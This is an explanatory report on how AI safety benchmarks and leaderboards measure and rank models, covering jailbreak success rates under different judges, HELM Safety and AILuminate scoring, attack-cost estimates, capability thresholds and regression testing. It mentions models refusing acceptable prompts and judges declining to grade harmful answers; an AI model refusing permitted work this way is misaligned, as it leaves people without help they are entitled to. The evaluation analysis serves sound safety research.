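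The requests themselves may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that another benchmark had listed as prohibited political activity. Complying with only one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy, and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers acceptable prompts like these would get a worse safety score for being helpful.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three small open-weight models with 50 requests, and judged success in three ways. Keyword matching counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. One method succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, but 2.7% of the time when an LLM judged the answers. Many of the answers merely restated the request.

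The order of the models was more stable than these figures suggest. Averaged over the eight methods, the success rates were:

| Way of judging | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| LLM judge | 10% | 23% | 47% |

All three put Llama 2 first for safety and Vicuna last, but the order could change completely when only one attack method was used. For one of the eight methods, Llama 2 had the highest attack success rate of the three models according to the classifier (60%) and the lowest according to the LLM judge (8%). Averaging over several methods probably helped keep the overall ranking stable, as did the wide gaps between these models.

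Scores from different tests are even harder to combine. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), an audit of ten models, gathers safety results from published sources and warns that readers can't use its table to confirm which model is safer. Confirming that would require fixed versions of the data and one testing procedure for all the models.

### How public safety leaderboards report uncertainty

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages a model's scores on five tests. They cover social bias, obviously harmful requests, adversarial conversations, resistance to attacks, and the balance between refusing too much and too little. Two LLM judges score the answers on every test except the one for bias. The launch post gives scores without confidence intervals. It says that the leaderboard can't be used to label a model safe because it doesn't cover all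 risks.

By 2025 the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, and that the tests may be too coarse to separate them. As a rough check, suppose a model scores 0.95 on every test and each answer either passes or fails. The four tests other than the bias test have 100, 321, 450 and 995 prompts, and sampling error on these four alone gives the overall average a margin of about ±0.011. A model at 0.98 is therefore probably better on these tests than one at 0.90, but sampling error could explain a gap of 0.01. More than half of this error comes from Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, which has only 100 prompts.

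An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 0.99 on four tests and 0.75 on the fifth averages 0.942, and ranks above a model that scores 0.93 on all five. The second model may be the better choice if the fifth test covers the most dangerous requests.

Kaiyom and colleagues also tested nine models on HarmBench, one of the five tests, with and without adversarial changes to the prompts. The changes reversed the order of 7 of the 36 pairs of models, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.61. Claude 3 Haiku led GPT-4o mini by 6 points on the plain prompts and trailed it by 14 on the adversarial ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on both.

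Some judges refused to grade harmful answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the HarmBench answers of one weak model, it returned a usable verdict on only 73% of them. Leaving out the ungraded answers could make the most harmful models look safer, because judges are most likely to refuse to grade their worst answers. Kaiyom and colleagues instead used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which graded nearly all the answers.

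The AILuminate benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades models instead of ranking them. MLCommons says the official test has 12,000 private prompts per language. A model's grade depends mainly on how its share of violating answers compares with that of a reference built from two of the safest small open-weight models. "Very Good" means at most half the reference's share, "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times, and "Poor" means more than three times. If the reference improves, a model's grade can therefore drop even though the model hasn't changed.

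*AILuminate* (2025), the paper behind the benchmark, identifies the judge as the largest source of error and says that a model's error band can span several grades. The benchmark's designers tuned the judge to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. The paper argues that dividing a model's harm rate by the reference's substantially reduces this problem because the reference has the same bias, but false flags raise both rates and pull the ratio towards 1. If the true harm rates are 1% for a model and 4% for the reference, the ratio is 0.25, or "Very Good". With a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, the measured rates are 3.9% and 6.5%, and the ratio is 0.60, or "Good".

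The top grade, "Excellent", is the only absolute one, and it allows violations in at most 0.1% of answers, or 12 of 12,000. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe answers would put a perfectly safe model at the limit. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, none of which has this grade. It shows one overall grade per system, with a general warning about "substantial uncertainty".

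FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the worst case more directly. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. The estimate was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. A gap this large is good evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had stronger safeguards against these attacks. But $14,000 is only a lower limit, so the test can't rank those two models against each other or show that either is secure.

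### Capability thresholds

These leaderboards compare models with one another, while developers' safety frameworks assess whether a model has reached a given level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists levels that call for stronger protections, even if the model is safer than its rivals. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request may still have a dangerous capability, which someone could use if they got past its safeguards.

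Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's tests and risks, applies two such thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

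These thresholds are descriptions, so a test score is only indirect evidence that a model has reached one. Unlike the pass marks in the previous section, they call for evidence that a model is below a dangerous level, so the upper end of its confidence interval has to be below the mark. Suppose a developer treats 50% on a set of 100 expert tasks as a warning level, and a model scores 44%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 52%, so the test doesn't rule out that the model has reached the warning level.

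Expert judgement fills much of this gap. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR points out that it depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on an earlier system card, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk, which makes the uncertainty easier to express.

A comparison with another model can sometimes help to show whether a new one has reached a threshold:

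| | New model is less capable | New model is more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model is below the threshold | New model is below it too | Not settled |
| Earlier model is above the threshold | Not settled | New model is above it too |

Anthropic used the top-left case for Claude Sonnet 5. The model's system card concludes that it is below the threshold for automating AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This reasoning holds only if the evaluations cover the relevant skills and the judgement about Mythos 5 was right.

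Similar capability to an earlier model is weaker evidence, particularly if the earlier model was close to the threshold. The system card for Claude Opus 5 describes its AI research skills as comparable to those of Mythos 5, but also includes a direct assessment that it is not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5 may be an uncertain reference point for CB-2, because in its system card Anthropic called the finding that it had not reached that level a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

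### Detecting a regression between versions

Relative comparisons work much better for checking whether an update has made a model less safe, because the evaluator can test both versions with the same prompts, safeguards, settings, number of tries and judge.

Suppose the old version fails 10 of 2,000 prompts and the new one fails 24. Both fail on the same 6 prompts, so the old version alone fails on 4 and the new version alone fails on 18. A fair coin would split 22 tosses at least this unevenly about 0.4% of the time, so the update probably made the model less safe on this kind of prompt. The developer can investigate before release without knowing how either version compares with a rival model.

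The judge's errors partly cancel if it treats both versions alike, but they may not if the update changed the model's style, for example by making it apologise less. People should therefore review the answers to the 22 prompts on which the versions differ, without knowing which version gave which answer. Running these prompts several times would also show whether the differences persist or come from randomness in the answers.

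Finding no significant difference between two versions is weaker evidence. If each version failed 10 prompts and they shared 4 of those failures, the new version's true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percentage points higher than the old one's, which is a large increase when the measured rate is 0.5%.
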